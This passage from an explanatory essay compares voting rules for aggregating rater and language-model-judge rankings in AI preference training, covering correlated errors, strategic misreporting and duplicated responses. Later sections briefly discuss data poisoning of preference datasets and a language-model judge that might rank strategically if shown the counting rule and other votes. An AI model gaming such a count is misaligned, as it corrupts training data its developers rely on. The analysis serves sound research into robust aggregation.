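| Instant-runoff, first round | A 6, B 4, C 3 | B 4, C 3, A 2 |
| Instant-runoff, final round | B 7, A 6 | C 5, B 4 |

Both rules now choose C. Instant-runoff eliminates A first instead of C, and A's two votes pass to C. Borda and repeated runoff also produce the same full order (C, B, A), which matches the pairwise majorities.

Borda had already chosen C without weights, and it does so whenever the bloc counts for more than one vote and fewer than ten. Instant-runoff chooses C only if the bloc counts for more than one vote and fewer than three, which requires a correlation above 0.2. If C is the right winner, a developer who underestimated the correlation would therefore get the wrong one from instant-runoff but not from Borda.

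The agreement also depends on reducing the weight of only one group. If errors within each of the other two groups are also correlated at 0.4, those groups count as about 1.8 and 1.7 votes. C again has the fewest first places, so it drops out and instant-runoff chooses B again, while Borda still chooses C.

Finding the blocs is harder than applying the weights. The developer has to measure correlations between raters on other questions with known answers, because even independent raters agree on a prompt when one response is clearly better. Kohli's estimates became stable only after 200 to 300 questions. Grouping judges by company instead would miss most of the shared error in Kohli's panel.

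Weighting is also hard to justify on contested prompts. Six people who dislike a response for the same moral reason are not repeating one person's mistake. If the count is meant to find a fair compromise, giving their votes less weight because they agree would be unfair.

Another option is to remove raters who disagree with the rest. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that an ensemble can drop its most extreme reward functions and still roughly match how annotators divide on each pair of responses. Removing outliers is useful for representing a population's preferences, but if the aim is to find a correct answer and most raters share an error, it may remove the only rater who is right.

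### Modelling the shared causes

*CARE* tries to separate quality from the hidden causes that push judges' scores in the same direction. In tests with 11 to 20 language-model judges, it combined their scores more accurately than standard methods such as averaging and majority voting. Kohli reports that an earlier version reduced error by up to 25%.

Afrin and Shihab found no such advantage in a smaller test. A weak language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and six methods of combining five judges' judgments each picked one answer per problem. A perfect method would have found a correct answer to about 37% of the problems. The plain average found one for 10.0%, *CARE* for 9.2% and the best methods for 10.8%. The test had too few correct answers to detect small differences between methods, but five judges did about three percentage points better in it than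 one.

Scores alone also cannot show such methods an error that every judge shares. Suppose every judge scores long answers one point too high. The scores would be identical if the judges were unbiased and long answers really were one point better. The amount of disagreement between judges does not reveal the error either, because an error they all share produces no disagreement. *CARE* and similar methods therefore need further assumptions about how bias works, or outside evidence such as verified answers. Methods that combine rankings need them too, because rankings contain less information than the scores behind them.

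### Asking raters to predict one another

Surprisingly popular voting gets more information from the raters. Prelec and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for questions with a few possible answers. Each person gives an answer and predicts what others will say, and the method chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted.

For example, suppose 60% of people answer "yes" when asked whether São Paulo is the capital of Brazil, and on average, people predict that 75% will. The answer "no" gets 40% of the votes but a predicted share of only 25%, so the method correctly chooses it. People who know that the capital is Brasília tend to know that many others will get it wrong, and they predict accordingly.

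*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues) extended the method to rankings and found that even a little information about predictions helped. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) then adapted it for raters who each see only a few of the items. Its more successful version uses votes and predictions to find the most likely order within each small set, then combines these orders with a rule such as Borda or Copeland.

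They tested it on 432 people, who ranked countries, films and paintings as in SP-Rank. They estimate that fewer than 20% of the participants were experts, so a simple count would mostly reflect the views of people who knew little. The stronger version beat all the ordinary voting rules, and the weaker version beat all but the Schulze method, which it matched.

The SP-Rank dataset allows a larger comparison. The table shows the Kendall correlation between the combined and true orders, averaged over the same three subjects.

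| Items shown to each participant | Vote and prediction | Borda, votes only | Borda, with predictions | Copeland, votes only | Copeland, with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four out of 50 | Full order of the four | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Five out of 36 | Full order of the five | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Five out of 36 | Best two, unordered | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Five out of 36 | Best one | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

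Adding predictions made far more difference than changing the voting rule usually does. Naming the best two items worked nearly as well as ranking all five, and it takes less effort.

The size of the improvement may not carry over to preference data. The votes-only results are surprisingly poor, even for country populations, so careful annotators would leave fewer errors to correct. The researchers also used the true order, which a developer would not have, to show together items spaced six places apart. The number of responses the theory requires grows in proportion to the number of possible orders in each set, which is 24 for four items and 120 for five.

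Hosseini and colleagues did not test instant-runoff on SP-Rank. It would be a poor choice for the final step because each small set leaves out most of the items.

A developer could easily ask language-model judges to predict one another's rankings, but the method needs some raters who can give the right answer and predict that the majority will be wrong. It could not have corrected the 51 sentence pairs on which all nine of Kohli's models were wrong, unless at least one model had been able to give the right answer. Questions of value have no hidden truth for experts to know, so the method might favour a minority view on them simply because people had underestimated how common it was.

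### How independent draft forecasters are

Forecasters of the basketball draft are not independent either. Their mock drafts are public, and Fisher and Montague note that NBA.com and HoopsHype both publish consensus versions, which a forecaster can read before finishing a list. Copying a good consensus makes one forecast more accurate but adds little to the combined ranking. Forecasters also get information from agents and teams, and several may hear the same rumour.

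The forecasters' errors were probably highly correlated, though Fisher and Montague do not measure this. If the 70 forecasters in 2019 had been equally skilled and made independent errors, their combined forecast should have beaten nearly all of their individual ones. Instead, repeated runoff reached only the 62nd percentile and Borda the 55th. Surprise trades made some of the shared error unavoidable.

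Andrew describes a similar problem in American football in *the nfl draft and the wisdom of crowds*. He combined 27 forecasts of the first round of the 2014 draft with a Borda-type count, and the result tied with the best individual forecast. Andrew calls the forecasters' opinions "far from independent" and thinks they moved towards one another's predictions. He also thinks some of the unusual lists contained information the others lacked. For example, four forecasters correctly put Ja'Wuan James 19th, but 21 left him out of the first round, and the combined list put him 31st.

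Andrew picked these cases after the draft, when he knew which unusual predictions had come true, so they are weak evidence that outliers deserve more influence, though they suggest that Borda's sensitivity to unusual lists is sometimes useful. Repeated runoff would probably have given those four forecasters even less influence over James's place.

Repeated runoff did better than Borda in the basketball study even though the forecasters shared many errors, so correlated errors alone are not a reason to reject it for AI training. But forecasters who copy one another mostly gather around a sensible consensus, with a few unusual lists outside it. Runoff handles that pattern well, but it is much less suited to cases where the largest bloc of raters is wrong.

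## Strategic raters and duplicated responses

A rater may submit a misleading ranking by mistake or to change the result. No reasonable counting rule can entirely prevent deliberate misreporting. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, covers any rule that picks one winner from rankings without using chance, as long as at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either one particular rater's first choice always wins, or a rater can sometimes get a better result by lying.

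With only two options, a majority vote is safe from strategic raters, because a false vote can only help the option the rater likes less. With three, a single rater can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?* (Dellis and Kröger, 2024) gives an example with four voters. One honestly ranks A, B, C, two rank B, A, C, and one ranks C, A, B. The Borda count ties A and B at five points each. If the first voter submits A, C, B instead, B loses a point and A wins. Under instant-runoff, that voter cannot gain by submitting a false ranking.

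### False rankings in the thirteen-rater example

When all thirteen raters rank honestly, C wins under the Borda count and B wins under instant-runoff. The six raters who rank A, C, B prefer A to either winner. The table shows who wins if these six change their rankings and the other seven do not.

| What A's six supporters submit | Borda, nothing for unlisted | Borda, leftover points shared | Instant-runoff |
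|---|---|---|---|
| All six: A, C, B (honest) | C | C | B |
| All six: A only | A | B | B |
| All six: A, B, C | B | B | B |
| Three: C, A, B; three: A, C, B | C | C | C |

Under Borda, the six raters can make A win by listing only A, if unlisted options get no points. Five of them would be enough, since each short list takes one point from C. If the unlisted options share the leftover points, listing only A elects B, which all six like least. This tactic would also backfire under standard reward-model training.

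Option A loses to each rival 7 to 6 head-to-head, whatever its supporters do, so it cannot win a Borda count in which every ranking gives out all its points. If unlisted options get no points, however, raters can leave a rival off their rankings, and the points it would have received go to no one.

C's supporters can counter the short lists by moving to B. If two of the three put B first, B beats A by 13 points to 12. But they would have to predict the short lists, while A's supporters need only guess that a short list helps A. A developer also can't tell whether a rater kept a list short out of strategy or laziness, and this convention gives the rater's favourite the same advantage either way.

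Under instant-runoff, the six raters cannot elect A, but they can elect C, which they all prefer to B. If three of them put C first, C has six first places, B has four and A has three. A drops out, its three remaining rankings pass to C, and C wins by 9 to 4. Two raters would be enough, and C also wins if all six put it first. With only one, B and C tie for the fewest first places, and the tie-break decides the winner.

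Under instant-runoff, the lie in this example elects the Condorcet winner, and repeated runoff then gives the order C, B, A, which matches every pairwise majority. Under Borda, the successful lie elects the response that loses to both others head-to-head. Other examples could reverse this, but the comparison shows that a rule's resistance to lying is separate from the damage a lie does.

### Finding a lie that works

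Under Borda, a single rater who knows everyone else's rankings can easily find the most effective false ranking. To elect a chosen response, the rater puts it first and ranks its rivals from weakest to strongest. If this fails, no other complete ranking would have worked. A group has a harder problem, because its members must spread the lower places so that no rival gets too many points. But if unlisted responses get no points, the group does best when every member lists only the response they want to elect.

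Instant-runoff is harder to manipulate than Borda because changing one ranking can change which option is eliminated first, and therefore every later round. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, cite a proof by Bartholdi and Orlin that this difficulty can protect instant-runoff from manipulation when there are many options. Submitting a short list also helps a rater less than it does under Borda. With three options it never helps, because the second choice counts only after the first is eliminated. With four or more it occasionally can, because ranking a second choice may keep that option in the count and eliminate a third choice with a better chance of winning.

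This protection offers little for preference data, where a rater often ranks only four responses. A computer can try all 24 possible orders, or all 40 if the rater may leave some responses unranked. Raters still can't easily manipulate such a count, because they don't know one another's rankings.

Instant-runoff seems harder to manipulate than Borda when information is limited. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe an experiment by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks learned to exploit Borda fairly easily but had trouble with instant-runoff. Dellis and Kröger cite simulations from the 1980s in which instant-runoff gave voters fewer opportunities to gain by lying than several other rules.

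When a voter can gain by lying, though, a random ballot is more likely to help them under instant-runoff than under Borda. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues generated five-voter elections in which one voter could gain by lying, then calculated how often a random ballot would improve the result for that voter. It would do so 12.8% of the time under Borda and 29.9% under instant-runoff, probably because the lower places on a ballot often don't affect an instant-runoff result, so many different ballots have the same effect. The researchers chose only elections that were open to manipulation, so the figures don't measure how common such elections are. They plan to use these elections to test whether language models vote strategically, but have not yet reported results for any model.

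Borda does better on a different measure. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) ask how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would help that voter as much as the best lie. In the 21-voter version of their four-candidate example, one voter's last choice wins under both rules if that voter is honest, but a lie makes the third choice win. Two extra copies of the honest ballot would achieve as much under Borda, while instant-runoff could require 20, depending on how the count breaks a tie.

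With m options and n voters, a lie can be worth as many as m − 2 honest votes under Borda and n − 1 under instant-runoff. Borda's advantage therefore depends on having many raters and few responses. If five raters rank nine responses, a lie can be worth up to seven honest votes under Borda but only four under instant-runoff. Berker and colleagues also prove that no rule that treats voters equally and gives every option some chance to win can guarantee a maximum below m − 2 for every number of voters.

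These are worst cases for complete rankings, so they don't cover the short lists that let A win above. They also suggest that whoever recruits the raters can change the result of a Borda count without asking anyone to lie, if adding a few honest allies has as much effect as a lie.

### How people vote when they can see the other ballots

Dellis and Kröger tested both rules on 104 people in laboratories in Quebec City and Montréal. Each participant voted alongside three computerised voters, whose ballots they saw before voting, and had to rank all three or four candidates. The winning candidate determined the participant's payoff, from 40 dollars for their favourite to 10 dollars for the worst of four candidates, and the experimenters paid out one election drawn at random. Participants faced six sets of ballots under each rule, each set twice in a row.

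On the first attempt, participants cast one of the best possible ballots 49.2% of the time under Borda and 35.4% of the time under instant-runoff. Luck probably explains much of the instant-runoff result, because participants cast the same ballots almost as often, 34.4% of the time, in elections where those ballots were not the best choice. Under Borda, they did so 20.4% of the time. Participants who found a best ballot under Borda cast it again on the second attempt 92% of the time, compared with 61% under instant-runoff.

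Only 20.0% of participants' first-attempt ballots were honest under instant-runoff, about the same as the 18.6% under Borda. This counts against the argument, sometimes made by supporters of instant-runoff, that voters who can't work out a strategy will be honest. The most common ballot under instant-runoff, at 38.5%, swapped the participant's first and second choices. That swap helps A's supporters in the thirteen-rater example, but participants used it about as often when it could not help them. In one election where an honest ballot was the only best choice under both rules, 54.8% of participants were honest under Borda but just 22.1% under instant-runoff.

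This matters for training because a failed manipulation still leaves a false ranking in the data. If raters try to influence the result, instant-runoff may make them less successful without making their rankings more truthful. However, participants in the experiment knew the other votes and earned money from the outcome, while most annotators do neither.

### Who would misreport preference data

Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences, because standard training ranks responses by Borda count, which voters can manipulate. The argument is sound, but they infer the incentive from voting theory and did not test whether annotators act on it. An annotator would act on the incentive only if they cared how the finished model behaves and had some idea of how the others would answer.

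Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse labelers who do care. In their model, each response has a list of features, each labeler values it by a weighted sum of them, and training tries to maximise the labelers' total value. One of their examples has two labelers and two responses:

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
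| Response a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Response b | 0.75 | 0 |

The first labeler cares only about the first feature and the second labeler only about the second. If both are honest, a wins with a total value of 1, against 0.75 for b. If the first labeler instead pretends to dislike the second feature as strongly as they like the first, the total value based on reported preferences is 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b, so training picks b. The first labeler's actual value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

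Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under an existing training method, one labeler who lies strategically can in the worst case make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. Methods that never reward lying also do poorly in the worst case. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, such a method must either follow one labeler or always choose between the same two outcomes, so with k labelers its worst-case total value is at most 1/k of what the best policy would achieve.

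They compromise by estimating each labeler's weights separately and taking the median for each feature. If three labelers give a feature weights of 0, 0.2 and 1, the median is 0.2, and the third labeler cannot raise it by claiming a weight of 10. A small incentive to lie remains because the estimates are uncertain, but it shrinks as each labeler judges more pairs. The method also prefers policies that do well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. The guarantees assume that a policy can adjust each feature independently, which real text rarely allows. For example, longer answers tend to contain both more facts and more errors.

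*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends rules that are less open to manipulation than Borda-like averaging, and suggests ones that always elect a Condorcet winner. But by Berker and colleagues' measure, those rules are more open to manipulation than Borda when the panel is large. A lie can be worth at least (n − 1)/2 honest votes under any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, compared with m − 2 under Borda.

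Ordinary annotators probably have little reason to study the counting rule. They may care about a political or religious answer, but they usually see a small share of the data and are paid for finishing tasks, so carelessness is a more likely problem than strategic ranking. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that research on annotators' incentives mostly assumes contracted professionals. When a company instead trains a model on its users' choices, those users are unvetted, and some may have strong views about how the model should behave.

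A reward model does not rank responses strategically, because it scores each one without any information about the other rankings or how the developer will combine them. A language-model judge could reason about how its ranking would affect the result if its prompt described the counting rule and the other votes, so a developer should leave both out.

The people behind the raters are a more realistic concern. A company that supplies annotations, or whose model is one of those the panel compares, may know the counting rule and profit from the result. A supplier may also already know which answers a given model wrote. On public leaderboards, someone who wants to promote a model must first work this out, as *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes.

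In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds false preferences to a dataset and, unlike a strategic voter, may simply want to do harm. Neither Borda nor instant-runoff is likely to stop an attacker who controls a large share of the rankings. Limiting each supplier's influence and checking raters on prompts with known answers would probably help more than changing the voting rule.

### Near copies of a response

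Duplicated responses can change a count even when no one intends it. Developers often sample several responses from one model, and some may be nearly identical. In ordinary preference data, duplication is probably a more common problem than strategic voting.

Suppose three raters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins under either rule. Now add B2, a near copy of B that every rater places directly below it. Three raters rank A, B, B2 and two rank B, B2, A. The Borda count gives B seven points, A six and B2 two. B wins because each of its two supporters now puts it two points ahead of A, while each of A's three supporters puts A only one point ahead of B. Instant-runoff still elects A, which has three of the five first places.

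Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, trained a small language model on preferences with the same structure. They asked for a favourite colour and generated 2,048 comparisons from an artificial population in which 60% preferred blue to red. With only those two colours, the model trained with standard RLHF almost always answered "blue". When they added green, which everyone ranked directly below red, the trained model almost always answered "red". Green occupies the same places in the rankings as B2, though it isn't a copy of red, so the experiment shows that this weakness of the Borda count can carry over to a trained policy.

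A second training method chose blue in both cases. It is meant to produce a maximal lottery, a way of choosing responses at random that does at least as well as any other in pairwise votes. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues did not test instant-runoff.

The colour example depends on everyone agreeing that the copy is slightly worse. If raters were evenly split between B and B2, each would average 4.5 points and A would still win with six. But evenly matched copies can still change the order, because each one repeats a comparison. In the thirteen-rater example, A finishes one Borda point ahead of B. Suppose the model had written three more versions of A, and raters were evenly split over which version was best. Each extra version would add seven points to B's total and 6.5 to A's, putting B half a point ahead of A, though C would still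 win.

Instant-runoff avoids both problems if the rankings are complete and raters place the copies next to each other. When one copy is eliminated, its votes pass to the other, which ends up with the votes a single version would have had. Voting theorists call this property independence of clones, which Tideman introduced in 1987. It can fail when raters rank only some of the responses. If three raters name only A, two name only B and two name only B2, instant-runoff eliminates one of the copies, and its two votes can't pass to the other because those raters didn't rank it. A then wins by 3 to 2, although four of the seven raters wanted B or its copy. Borda also elects A from these lists, so when each rater names only one response, duplication hurts the duplicated response under both rules.

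Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extend the idea to reward models. Under their criterion, adding a near copy of a response should barely change any response's reward, and they prove that standard training can violate it. In a case study, they had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A standard reward model gave its highest average score to descriptions about romance. When the researchers added near copies of some descriptions and retrained the model, descriptions about art had the highest average score.

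Their remedy gives less weight to responses that have close neighbours. It represents each response as a point in a space and weights it by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. In one example, adding a near copy of a response with a weight of 0.375 leaves the two with weights of 0.025 and 0.395, a total only slightly above the original weight. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. With this method, the average scores in the Paris study hardly changed when the copies were added.

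The guarantee assumes that raters value similar responses almost equally, so the method would not fix the example with B2. Even if A has a weight of one half and the two versions of B have a quarter each, B still finishes ahead of A because it beats its copy on all five rankings. The method also needs a good measure of similarity. Procaccia and colleagues use text embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may have almost the same embedding even though one contains a wrong digit, and treating them as copies would discount the comparison that matters most.

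Procaccia and colleagues say that their case study does not show how common near copies are in practice. A developer could measure this and remove most of the copies before raters see the responses, which would also save annotation time. Removing them would be worthwhile even with repeated runoff. If the consensus order is A, B, B2, splitting it into pairs gives the reward model nearly the same comparison twice, A over B and A over B2, so prompts with many copies would still have too much influence on training.
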